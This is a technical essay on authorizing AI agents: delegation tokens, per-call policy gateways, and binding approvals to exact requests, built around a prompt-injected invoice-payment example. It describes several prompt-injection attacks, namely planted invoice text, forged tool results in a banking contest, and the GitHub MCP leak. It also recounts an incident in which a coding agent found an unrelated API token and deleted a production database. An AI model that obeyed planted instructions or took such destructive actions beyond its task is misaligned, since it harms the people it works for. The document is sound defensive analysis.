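The token has one scope, which the authorization server chose at the latest exchange. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting scopes to prevent abuse but don't require the new scope to be a subset of the old one. A well-run authorization server will enforce that rule anyway, but the payment service has to trust that it did, because a token from a careless server looks the same. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another draft for the IETF, therefore describes the nested record as "history for audit, not enforced authority".

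OpenID Connect for Agents goes further by recording a scope at every step of the delegation chain. The service that receives the token must check that each scope is a subset of the delegator's and that the recipient in one step is the delegator in the next. It must also check that the dates are in order and that it trusts each issuer. These checks let the service enforce the recorded limits. However, the chain is an optional field, and separate signatures on its steps are also optional. Without those signatures, the service must trust that the issuer of the final token copied the history correctly.

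### Narrowing a token offline

With Token Exchange, an agent must contact the authorization server each time it delegates. South considers this a good fit for centrally managed systems because it keeps policy in one place and simplifies revocation, but it adds delay. A macaroon is a token whose holder can narrow its permissions without contacting anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (*Macaroons*, 2014) designed it for cloud services.

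Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. If the payment service used macaroons, the chain could go like this:

1. The payment service picks a random identifier n and computes s₀ = HMAC(K, n), where K is a secret that only the payment service has. It gives n and s₀ to the invoice agent.
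2. The invoice agent writes a restriction, called a caveat: c₁ = "amount ≤ €5,000". It computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and gives the payment agent n, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The payment agent adds c₂ = "operation = create payment". It computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) and gives the transfer agent n, c₁, c₂ and s₂.
4. The transfer agent sends all of this to the payment service with its request. The payment service starts from K, recomputes s₀, s₁ and s₂, and compares the last value with the one it received. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

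The transfer agent would need s₁ to remove c₂, but it never received s₁ and can't derive it from s₂. It needs only s₂ to add another caveat. Any holder can therefore narrow the macaroon but not widen it.

Caveats can also restrict the time of a request or the network address it comes from. A third-party caveat requires fresh proof from another service, such as proof that an abuse-detection system has approved the request.

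The main disadvantage is that checking a macaroon requires the secret K, and anyone who has K can also create macaroons. This is not a problem when the payment service checks tokens it issued itself. But a company that wanted several outside services to accept its tokens would have to give each service K, which would also let that service forge new tokens.

Biscuit tokens solve this with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can create. According to the Biscuit documentation, a token's holder can add a restricting block offline, but changing or removing an existing block makes the signature check fail. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) also justifies the new design by noting that a macaroon caveat is just a string of bytes, so each developer has to invent a way to write and test conditions. Biscuit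 provides a Datalog-based logic language for this, which can express roles, hierarchies and delegation. The project now belongs to the Eclipse Foundation and was still under active development in November 2026.

Offline narrowing makes authority harder to revoke. If the manager revokes the invoice agent's access, the transfer agent's token may keep working until it expires, because nobody has a list of the tokens further down the chain. South calls this largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many operations each credential allows, so that a late revocation allows at most a known number of payments. Birgisson and colleagues suggest macaroons that last only seconds, or a third-party caveat that requires fresh proof from a revocation service. The second option brings back the online call that macaroons were meant to avoid.

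Token Exchange doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Revoking the manager's token therefore stops the agent's token only if the system in use passes the revocation on.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

The Biscuit token format doesn't specify how to look up an agent's public key or where to put the token in a request. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) adds both in its Agent Identity Protocol. The protocol gives long-lived agents an identifier under their organization's domain name, where a service can find their public keys. A temporary agent uses its public key as its identifier. The protocol also defines how to carry tokens over MCP, the Agent2Agent protocol and ordinary web requests.

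One of Prakash's examples is structured like the invoice chain. An orchestrating agent starts with access to all tools and a budget of $5.00. It gives a research agent the search and browse tools and $0.50. The research agent gives a temporary agent only the search tool and $0.10. Each delegation must include a written reason, and the first block limits how many delegations can follow. When the temporary agent finishes, it can add a signed block containing the cost, $0.03 in this example, and a hash of its result.

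In Prakash's tests of the Rust implementation, verifying a simple one-hop token took 0.049 milliseconds, and verifying a chain of five delegations took 0.745 milliseconds. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In ten runs with two agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2,749, or 0.086%. Everything except the model ran on one computer, so these figures leave out most network delays. Even so, cryptography seems unlikely to make delegation too slow for agents.

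The security results are less informative. AIP rejected all 600 attempts in six categories of attack, and all 100 attempts to widen a scope in a separate test. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six categories. The other two, exceeding the maximum number of delegations and leaving the reason blank, break rules that ordinary tokens don't have. Prakash did not compare AIP with a working OAuth 2.1 system. Each category also repeated much the same attack 100 times against a fixed check, so the number of attempts adds little evidence.

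None of the six categories was prompt injection, and Prakash places an agent's misuse of permitted tools outside what the token can address. The written reason for a delegation can be any text that isn't blank, so a misled invoice agent could write "pay supplier invoice" and pass the check. Each token also contains a budget ceiling, but the service that checks the token doesn't add up what the agent has spent. The final block doesn't fix this, because by default the agent reports its own costs.

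### Comparing scopes from different organizations

The subset rule works only if someone can tell whether one scope is part of another. This is easy inside one company, because the same people define all the scopes. It is harder when a delegation chain crosses into another organization.

Chen and colleagues describe a manufacturer whose purchasing agent contacts a supplier for the first time. The two companies have never exchanged keys or agreed on a login system. Without calling the manufacturer's servers, the supplier needs to confirm that the agent has authority for this order and that any agents in between only narrowed that authority. A format like Biscuit could help the supplier check the signatures once it had found a trusted key, but the supplier would still have to understand what the manufacturer meant by each permission.

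According to Jones and colleagues, the meaning of a scope is specific to each service, which should document it. Suppose the company's scope is "create_payments" and a bank uses "payments:write". A program that compares the names would find no overlap, but a person who reads the bank's documentation might find that "payments:write" also permits changing the payee of an existing payment. Replacing the company's scope with the bank's would then widen the agent's authority, even if every signature in the chain were valid.

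Identical permission names can also mislead, because two services may define them differently. At one service, "create_payments" could mean preparing a payment for a person to release, while at another it could mean sending the money immediately. A check that compares only the names would pass, and the agent would gain a power that nobody meant to give it.

Conditions can also be lost when a delegation passes from one system to another. If the bank's tokens have no field for a spending limit, they cannot carry the company's €5,000 limit. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, observes that systems often pass on only some of the conditions attached to a delegation. The receiving system may then authorize more than the original principal intended.

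A shared policy language such as Biscuit's would let both sides write rules in the same form, but they would still have to agree on what "payment" and "supplier" refer to. Two organizations can settle that in advance with a table of equivalent scopes, but the manufacturer and the supplier in Chen and colleagues' example have had no chance to do so.

### A valid chain for the wrong payment

Suppose the invoice chain has none of these problems. Every agent is who it claims to be, every signature is valid, every scope is a subset of the one before, and the bank and the company agree on what the scopes mean. The transfer agent may then make any payment of up to €5,000, so the chain permits a payment of €4,800 to the attacker as well as to the real supplier.

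Bucci and Lu describe a gap between the authority a principal has in mind and its technical form. A credential can authorize a class of actions without including the conditions the principal would apply to each one.

Narrowing the delegation would not necessarily prevent the payment to the attacker. The invoice agent could create a fresh token for each invoice, valid for one payment of one amount to one account, but it would take the account number from the invoice. If it followed the hidden instruction, it would create a token that permitted only a payment of €4,800 to the attacker. That payment is a subset of the agent's own scope, so the delegation would comply with the rule.

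The limit has to come from something other than the attacker's invoice. The finance manager could add a caveat to the first token requiring the payee to be an approved supplier, and no agent further down the chain could remove it. The delegation would carry this condition to the payment service, but the service would still have to stop the attack by checking the account against the company's supplier list when the request arrived.

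The same goes for the rule that every payment needs a matching purchase order. The manager can write that rule into a token in January, but whether a particular order is still unpaid in June depends on what the company has paid since.

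## Deciding each request when it is made

When the invoice agent asks to pay the attacker, its identity and delegation are both valid. The problem is the payment itself, so the company needs to check each payment.

### Two payments, one token

Suppose the agent sends two requests in the same minute with the same access token. One pays €4,800 to an approved supplier against an open purchase order. The other pays €4,800 to the attacker's account. Company policy allows only the first.

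Any test that looks only at the credential, even one that checks the identity, the scope and the whole delegation chain, has to accept both payment requests or reject both, so either the attacker is paid along with the supplier or neither is paid.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández put this into notation:

AuthN(A) ⇏ AuthZ(q)

Authenticating an agent does not imply that its request is authorized: AuthN(A) ⇏ AuthZ(q), where AuthN(A) means that agent A has authenticated and AuthZ(q) means that request q is authorized. Delegation does not imply authorization either: Delegate(U, A, κ) ⇏ AuthZ(q), where user U has given the agent a capability κ. Authentication and delegation may both be necessary, but neither is enough.

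Issuing a separate token for each payment would not avoid the problem. The issuer would need the same facts about each payment, so the decision would only happen earlier.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández list the facts that define a request. For the invoice agent, each can change the answer while the others stay the same:

| Part of the request | How it could change the answer |
|---|---|
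| Agent | The invoice agent may pay suppliers, but the travel-booking agent may not |
| Action | The agent may create a payment but not cancel one |
| Arguments | The payee's account belongs to the supplier or to the attacker |
| Resource | The money comes from the purchasing account or from the payroll account |
| Context | The purchase order is still unpaid, or the company paid it on Monday |
| Policy version | The limit is €5,000, or the company has since lowered it to €4,000 |
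| Time | The request arrives before or after its approval runs out |

They also include a nonce, a value used once so that nobody can submit an old request again.

Context is especially hard to put into a credential. If a supplier sends a reminder for an invoice the company has already paid, the agent may try to pay it again. The agent, payee, amount and order number are the same as before, and only the state of the purchase order has changed.

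Complete mediation is the security principle that a system should check every access at the point of use. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 primary sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply it to every tool call, including calls that only read data. They argue that a broad credential granted when an agent starts should not count as permission for whatever the agent does later.

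### A deletion without an attacker

In April 2026, a coding agent used by PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched the code and found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to its task.

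In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane of PocketOS, posting as lifeof_jer, reported that an AI agent deleted the company's production data with one API call in nine seconds. The backups were lost too because Railway kept them in the same volume. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) quotes Crane's explanation that PocketOS had created the token for "routine domain operations" and would never have stored it if anyone had known it could delete production volumes.

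Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog, "The request was authenticated, and our API honored it". The API would have honored the same request from an automated script or a person at a command line. Railway later recovered the data.

A narrower scope would have prevented this deletion, because a token that could only manage domains could not have deleted a volume. But some tokens have to be able to delete volumes. With those, whether a request is safe to allow depends on which volume it would delete and what the agent is supposed to be working on.

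### Why the model can't do the checking

When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, it listed the safety rules it had broken. A rule in a prompt is just another piece of text, which the model may or may not follow.

Prompt injection makes this worse because the attacker's text reaches the same model that is supposed to apply the rule. If the invoice agent is instructed to compare each payee with the supplier list, the attacker can plant text saying that someone has already done so.

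Attackers used that trick in a public contest run by APort, a company that develops authorization software for agents. Participants competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to talk an AI banking agent into sending money to recipients its policy did not allow. In *APort Vault* (2026), APort's founder Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models in a simulated bank, with and without a check outside the model.

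In 103 of the attacks, the attacker's message contained a forged result from the bank's tool for verifying recipients. When Uchibeke replayed the full conversations without the outside check, seven of the 14 models acted on the forged result at least once, and money went to a forbidden recipient in 111 of 1,441 runs. With the check in place, this happened in none of 1,234 runs. The check compared the actual recipient with the permitted list and ignored the conversation, so the forged result could not affect its decision.

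Three levels of the contest had policies that allowed some recipients and forbade others. On these levels, models without the check made forbidden payments in 140 of 76,842 runs. The check reduced this to 0 of 69,297 runs, while still allowing successful payments in 25,370 of them.

The models resisted most of these attacks by themselves and failed to do so in only 140 runs, under 0.2% of the total. Nearly half of those runs came from one participant's session, and five models made no forbidden payments. But a deployer can't count on having picked a model that will resist the next attack. No attack on these levels worked on more than five models, so switching models would probably defeat a known attack without giving general protection.

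*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports much wider differences between models. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios based on real agent failures, running each scenario five times. Among the models that completed every scenario, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. These are worst-case figures, because a model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call in any of the five runs.

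Input length also mattered. In Kodathala's test, a growing log contained a hidden instruction to leak data. One model refused the instruction when the log was 500 tokens long but followed it at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens.

Adding a second model as a guard stops only some attacks. A content-safety classifier flagged four of Kodathala's eight attacks. The other four looked harmless because they were ordinary requests from someone who was not authorized to make them.

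### The Open Agent Passport

The check in the APort contest was an implementation of the Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposed as an open specification. A passport is a signed document that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. For a payment, the check goes like this:

1. The agent's framework, the software that runs the model and its tools, pauses the tool call before it takes effect.
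2. The check verifies the passport's signature and confirms that the passport is active.
3. It confirms that the passport includes the required capability, such as "payments.charge".
4. It looks up the rules for that kind of action. If there are none, it denies the call.
5. It tests the call's arguments against the rules, for example whether the amount is over the limit or the recipient is off the list.
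6. It returns its decision and signs a record of it.

The rules can only compare values and look them up in lists. The decision doesn't involve a model, so the same inputs always give the same result. If the decision service is unavailable, the call fails unless the operator has chosen otherwise. The specification also allows a third result, which refers the call to a person, but the reference implementation didn't yet support it in March 2026.

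With the supplier list in its passport, the invoice agent could not pay the attacker, however thoroughly the planted text had convinced the model.

Uchibeke's first paper reported that attackers succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a restrictive one. This is weak evidence of how well the check distinguishes between payments, because the permissive policy accepted any recipient and the restrictive one allowed no payments. The later replay is better evidence because its policies had to allow some payments. But every request in the replay came from an attack, so the results don't show how often the check would block a legitimate customer.

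### Moving the check to another machine

The Open Agent Passport relies on the agent's framework to pause each call for a check, so someone who takes over the framework can skip the check. Kodathala therefore puts his check, aiAuthZ, on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for, so a misled agent can't read or rewrite the policy.

The gateway protects only the tools that go through it. In tests with two agent frameworks, Kodathala left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

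A gateway that covered only a list of approved tools would never have received the PocketOS agent's request to delete the volume either, because the agent sent it with curl, a command-line program for web requests. Kodathala's remedies are to switch off the overlapping tools, put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and keep secrets on the gateway. If PocketOS had kept its secrets there, the agent would have found no usable token in the code.

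aiAuthZ also checks who is giving the orders. Each user signs every message with a personal secret key. The gateway verifies the signature and records that user as the active one, and each tool call must cite the latest verified message. The gateway then applies three tests: whether the user's role may use the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable, and whether the calls are coming too fast.

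When several people share an agent, a guest in a shared channel might write that the owner has approved a shell command. The guest's signature identifies the guest, so the message does not count as the owner's approval.

| | Open Agent Passport | aiAuthZ |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the check | In the agent's framework, which may call a remote service | On a separate machine |
| Source of authority | The agent's signed passport | The user who sent the latest verified message |
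| Tests | Capabilities and limits on arguments | User's role, limits on arguments and call rate |
| Main way around it | A compromised framework skips the check | The agent uses tools that bypass the gateway |
| Reported decision time | 53 ms median for the cloud service | At most 0.03 ms for the policy evaluation |

The two times cover different work. Uchibeke's figure includes looking up the passport and signing the decision, while Kodathala's covers evaluating the rules locally. Both are much shorter than the model calls in Kodathala's tests, which took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

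aiAuthZ blocked all nine cases based on real agent failures, while a policy in the style of the Open Agent Passport blocked four. The five that only aiAuthZ blocked all involved someone posing as an authorized user. Kodathala rebuilt the Passport-style policy instead of running Uchibeke's code, so the result is best read as a test of what user identity adds.

The invoice attack is different because the finance manager did ask the agent to pay this week's invoices, and the planted text takes effect under her authority. Kodathala acknowledges that identity doesn't constrain such an attack and that only the limits on arguments and call rate still apply, so for the invoice agent both systems depend on the supplier list.

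That list can also block legitimate calls. Kodathala tested such a list on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that places malicious instructions in the material agents read. The list blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. When there was no attack, this reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models tested.

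### When every step is allowed

A series of calls can cause harm even when each call would pass a check. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with the official MCP server for GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A developer uses an agent to work on a public repository and a private one. An attacker files an issue, a public problem report, in the public repository.

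In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison reproduces part of the planted issue. In it, the attacker complains that the project's author isn't widely recognized and, as a remedy, asks the reader to read the README files in all the author's repositories and write about the author. An agent that obeys will read the private repositories. It can also publish what it finds, because the server lets it submit proposed changes to a public repository, where anyone can see them.

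As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the agent in the demonstration could reach the private data because it worked through the developer's own account. The attack exploited no bug in the GitHub server. The developer is allowed to read her private code and publish to her public repository, so checking either action alone would reveal nothing wrong.

She could have stopped the leak by reviewing each action before approving it. But the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow", according to the DevClass article *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

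Payments can add up in the same way. If the limit is €5,000 per payment, an agent can send €25,000 to one account in five parts. Uchibeke acknowledges that version 1.0 of the Open Agent Passport checks each call separately, so it can allow these split payments. A draft of version 1.1 adds running totals. Kodathala reports a similar limitation for sequences of permitted calls. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined actions among the field's main unsolved problems.

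### Bounded Agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, makes each decision depend on what the agent has already done. A gateway outside the model keeps a record of the session and consults it before every call. An agent's scope has four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle. X is a set of pairs of action types that the agent may not combine in the same session, even if it may take each one separately. For the GitHub case, X could contain the pair "read private code" and "publish".

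When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope for the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes but inherits every prohibition in either one, so delegation can never remove a forbidden pair.

An attacker may get around a forbidden pair of actions by adding a step. The agent could read a confidential file, copy its contents into an ordinary document and then send the document. Muruaga handles this by forbidding sequences of three or more actions. The gateway blocks the last action of such a sequence even if the agent did other things in between.

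Muruaga proves that no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list of forbidden pairs is complete and stays fixed during the session, and if the gateway handles requests one at a time. A forbidden outcome would need both actions of a listed pair, and once one action is on record, the gateway blocks the other. If the gateway handled requests simultaneously, two sub-agents could each take one action of the pair at the same moment.

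Another theorem concerns reach, which Muruaga calls the maximal blast radius. Every resource r gets a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1 for how much damage its misuse could do. Every agent in the chain has a ceiling β_max, from which the gateway subtracts what the session has already used up. The reach of the i-th agent, pᵢ, is:

BR(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ) }

In words, an agent can reach a resource if the resource is in its scope and the score fits within its remaining allowance. The theorem is that reach never grows along a chain:

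BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁)

Delegation can't add resources or increase the allowance, because the new agent's resources are a subset of the old agent's, its ceiling can't be higher, and everything the chain has already used counts against that ceiling.

Muruaga's sample scores are 0.88 for a production database, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.14 for a calendar entry. Suppose all four are in scope and the user starts with a ceiling of 1. By default, each delegation multiplies the ceiling by 0.7, so a sub-agent two steps down has a ceiling of 0.49. It can reach the document and the calendar but not the customer record or the database. If the session has already used 0.2, the sub-agent has 0.29 left and can reach only the calendar. An attacker who takes over that sub-agent is bound by the same limits.

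### What the tests found

Muruaga's evaluation covers 3,154 instances:

- 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected tool calls
- 400 attack tools from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench
- 949 AgentDojo pairs of a user's task and an injected one, to measure how much useful work agents still completed
- 609 AgentDojo pairs to measure security
- 99 delegation chains and 43 variants of attacks that Muruaga designed

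The two AgentDojo groups overlap, so there are fewer than 3,154 distinct cases.

For the AgentDojo security test, Muruaga didn't wait for a model to fall for an injection. He inserted the attacker's call right after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker had taken over the model completely. This tests the gateway regardless of how well a model resists attacks. The InjecAgent test likewise assumed that the model would make the attacker's call. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

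| Attack | No defense | Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm through a single action | 100% | 60.4% |

The reductions in destruction and manipulation came mostly from a separate check that compares each action with the task description the user declared at the start.

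The defense also reduced the share of legitimate user tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those actions.

The 60.4% in the last row matters most for the invoice agent. Those attacks needed only one action the agent was allowed to take, and a payment to the wrong account is an attack of this kind. Muruaga leaves checking arguments, such as the payee's account number, to other systems.

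Forbidding pairs of actions wouldn't solve the invoice problem either. A company could forbid paying after reading a document from outside, but reading invoices and paying them is the agent's whole job. Muruaga allows a declared task to lift the ban on a pair when the task needs both actions, as this one would. The proof would then cover only the pairs that are still forbidden.

It is also unclear how much the session history adds to a good policy for single calls. Muruaga ran AgentDojo with Progent, an earlier system that controls individual tool calls, using hand-written policies. Progent also stopped every attack in the available domains, with about the same effect on useful work. The GitHub leak is a better argument for keeping a history, since the developer might want any one of its calls on another day.

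The history also ends with the session. In one of Muruaga's own tests, an attacker had the agent read the data in one session and send it in the next, and the gateway allowed both.

### What resource servers already decide

A defender of OAuth could object that its designers never meant it to make these decisions. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes OAuth as a standard for delegating access and notes that the resource server still makes the authorization decisions. On this view, if Railway's API let a domain token delete a production database, Railway should fix its API.

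This is largely right about how the work is divided, and a resource server can do a lot with what it already has. A bank can refuse a payment that exceeds the account's limit. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended a safeguard from elsewhere in its product to API deletions, so that deleted volumes can be recovered for 48 hours, Tom's Hardware reported. That safeguard would have helped PocketOS even though Railway knew nothing about the agent's task.

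But the server often lacks facts that the decision depends on, such as the agent's task. Railway received a well-formed request to delete a volume, with no sign that the agent was supposed to be working in the staging environment. Similarly, the payment service lacks facts it needs if the purchase orders are in the company's own system.

The delegation chain may be missing too, or the token may list the agents but not their scopes.

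The server may also have information about only part of the session. In Invariant Labs' example, GitHub handles both the reading and the publishing, so it could connect them, although it would still have trouble distinguishing a leak from a developer's reuse of her own code. If the agent had sent the private code by email, GitHub would have a record of only the reading, and the email provider would have a record of only the sending.

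Ibrahim and Li propose adding these facts to the rules a service already uses. A request would have to satisfy the existing rules and fall under a valid delegation, whose conditions the service would check when the request is made. An employee could, for instance, let an agent read her mailbox only from inside the company network. An ordinary token can't reflect whether such a condition still holds, because its contents are fixed when the authorization server issues it.

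Muruaga also keeps the resource server's checks and adds the gateway in front of them. The gateway has a record of the task and the session, while the payment service has the current state of the account. For the invoice agent, either the gateway or the payment service would also need access to the purchase orders.

### When the written policy is wrong

All these checks apply the policy as written, but Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that a request can satisfy the written policy and still violate the one the company intended. A cryptographic proof that the request met the policy would have the same flaw. Recording the policy's version wouldn't correct it either, though it would show later which text was in force.

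The company's rule is to pay up to €5,000 to approved suppliers with a matching purchase order. A policy can easily get this rule wrong. If the policy identifies suppliers by name, an attacker can put a real supplier's name next to a different account number. If it sets the limit at 5000 and the payment service counts in cents, the agent can't pay more than €50. If "matching" covers the order number but not the amount, an invoice for €4,800 can match an order for €480.

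When a policy is too strict, legitimate payments fail and people soon complain, but a policy that is too loose may cause no visible trouble until someone exploits it. Uchibeke therefore claims his result of zero forbidden payments only for a correctly configured policy.

When Muruaga tested the full list of forbidden pairs, none of the data-stealing attacks in InjecAgent succeeded, but 39.9% succeeded after he removed a single pair.

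He also proposes that the company look for such gaps by listing the outcomes it wants to prevent and calculating what share of them its forbidden combinations cover. The policy for AgentDojo's office tasks scored a perfect 1.0, but four attacks that deleted files still succeeded because the policy didn't forbid reading a file and then deleting one.

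## Tying a decision to one exact request

When the company's decision point approves a payment of €4,800 to a supplier, its response may be only the word "true". That's enough if the payment service requested the decision itself and acts on it at once, but not if the agent carries the response to the payment service, because the agent could present it with a different payment.

### From a request to a signed approval

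Request binding puts a fingerprint of the request into the approval. The fingerprint is a hash, a short value that a program computes from a piece of text. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same one. For the invoice payment, the procedure could go like this:

1. The agent sends the proposed payment to the decision point, which checks it against the policy, the supplier list and the purchase order.
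2. If the payment passes, the decision point writes it in canonical form, the one spelling that both sides have agreed to use for that request.
3. The decision point computes the hash of that text.
4. It adds a nonce, an expiry time and the policy version, and signs all four values with its private key.
5. The agent sends the payment and the signed approval to the payment service.
6. The payment service, as the enforcement point, writes the payment it received in canonical form and computes the hash itself. It pays only if the hashes match, the signature is valid, the approval hasn't expired, the policy version is current and the nonce is new.

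In symbols, the approval of a request q is:

a = Sign_D(H(C(q)), n, t, v)

Here C converts a request to canonical form, H is the hash function, n is the nonce, t is the expiry time, v is the policy version, and D is the decision point's key. When a request q′ arrives, the payment service checks that H(C(q′)) equals the hash in the approval.

The canonical text for the payment might be:

```json
{"account":"DE02100100109307118603","action":"create_payment","agent":"invoice-agent","amount":"4800.00","currency":"EUR","order":"PO-1187"}
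```

If the agent replaces the account number with the attacker's, or the amount goes up by a cent, the payment service computes a different hash and refuses to pay.

The approval protects only what the text includes. This text doesn't name the account the money comes from, so the agent could use the same approval to pay the supplier from the payroll account.

The nonce limits the approval to a single use. Without it, the agent could submit the same payment twice, and both copies would match the hash. The policy version lets the payment service refuse an unexpired approval issued under an old policy, such as one from 11:59 when the company lowers its limit from €5,000 to €4,000 at noon.

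The agent must have no access to the signing key, or it could approve its own payments. The payment service must compute the hash from the payment it is about to make. If it accepted a hash from the agent, the agent could send the hash of one payment with the details of another.

### Two spellings of one payment

Programs often write the same data in different ways. Both of these lines describe a payment of 4,800 to the same account:

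```json
{"amount": 4800.00, "account": "DE02100100109307118603"}
{"account":"DE02100100109307118603","amount":4800}
```

The two lines differ in order, spacing and decimals, so their hashes don't match. If the decision point hashed the first line and the payment service hashed the second, the service would reject a legitimate payment.

A canonical form prevents this with fixed rules, such as sorting the fields by name, leaving out spaces and writing every amount with two decimals. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme is a published set of such rules for JSON, the data format used here. It doesn't define what the fields mean, so the company and the payment service still have to agree on whether an amount is in euros or cents.

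Two names that look identical can also fail to match, because a computer can store the "ü" in "Müller" either as one character or as a "u" followed by a separate character for the two dots. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) requires programs to compare strings exactly as they are, without first converting them to a common form, so the two versions of "Müller" count as different payees.

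Those mismatches only block legitimate payments. It is more dangerous when two programs read the same text differently. If a JSON object contains the field "account" twice, some programs use the first value and others use the last. The decision point could then check the supplier's account while the payment service paid the attacker's, and the hashes would match because both received identical text. A safe procedure rejects any request with a repeated field.

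The same web request can be written in more than one way. In one proposed OAuth extension, a header can use "HTTPSig", "httpsig" or "hTtPsIg" with the same meaning, but a signature over one spelling won't match another.

### What existing mechanisms cover

Several mechanisms already tie a token or a signature to part of a request. HTTP Message Signatures is a general standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. To cover the body, which would contain the payee and amount, the sender puts a hash of it, called a content digest, in a header and signs that header. Transaction tokens carry the details of a request between programs inside one organization.

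| Mechanism | Operation | Address | Payee and amount | Protection against reuse | Who issues or signs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scope | Class of operations only | No | No | Token expiry | Authorization server |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Yes | Optional | Yes, if the service defines fields for them | Token expiry | Authorization server |
| DPoP | HTTP method | Yes, without the query | No | Short time window; tracking of proof IDs and server nonces are optional | Client |
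| HTTP Message Signatures with a content digest | If the signer includes it | If the signer includes it | Yes, through the body | Optional timestamp and nonce | Whoever holds the key |
| OAuth draft using HTTP Message Signatures | HTTP method | Yes, in full | Recommended, through the body | Required timestamp and nonce | Client |
| Transaction tokens | Yes | No | Recommended | Expiry within minutes; ID tracking is optional | Token service inside the organization |

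None of the six has a standard field for the policy version.

Rich Authorization Requests let a client ask for permission to do something specific. In the main example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a client asks to transfer €123.50 to "Merchant A" and supplies the merchant's account number. If the user agrees, the authorization server passes these details to the payment service, and the two enforce them together. A token issued for the real supplier's account could not be used to pay the attacker.

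The payment service still has to match the approved details with the fields of the request it receives. Each service defines its own fields, so there is no standard way to compare two sets of details. Zehavi (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that the standard doesn't define a way for clients to look up a service's fields, so clients have to rely on private agreements. The standard also doesn't limit a token to one payment. The sample token lasts an hour, and an agent could use it twice within that hour unless the payment service prevented it.

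The details also pass through the user's browser on the way to the authorization server, and someone could change them there. Where this is a concern, Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that the client sign the request or send it directly to the server. That seems wise for any agent that operates a browser.

DPoP proofs cover much less of the request. According to the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a proof contains the request's method, its address without the query, a timestamp, a unique ID and a hash of the access token. The two €4,800 payments would have the same method and address, because the payee is in the body, so a proof made for one would also match the other.

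DPoP deliberately signs just enough to show that the client has the key, which avoids the "substantial difficulties" of converting web requests to a common form. The standard says that someone who can alter a message's contents might reuse a proof with a different body, but that an encrypted connection is good enough protection in many cases. Encryption keeps outsiders on the network from changing the payee, but it doesn't restrict the agent, because the agent is at one end of the connection and writes the payee itself.

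The standard also shows why the server should choose the nonce. A bank employee could prepare proofs on a bank computer, date them in the future and use them later on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. If each proof must contain an unpredictable value that the server has just issued, the employee can't prepare it in advance. Servers can also store the ID of every proof they accept, although this is hard when several servers handle the same address without sharing memory.

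### Signing the whole message

With HTTP Message Signatures, the signer lists the parts of the request to cover, writes each one on its own line and signs the result. The content digest is a hash of the body as sent, so the JSON needs no canonical form as long as the body arrives unchanged. If a gateway read the JSON and wrote it out again with different spacing, the digest would no longer match, even though the payment was the same. The method also doesn't suit a decision point that approves a payment before the agent's software has written the final message, because there is no body to hash yet.

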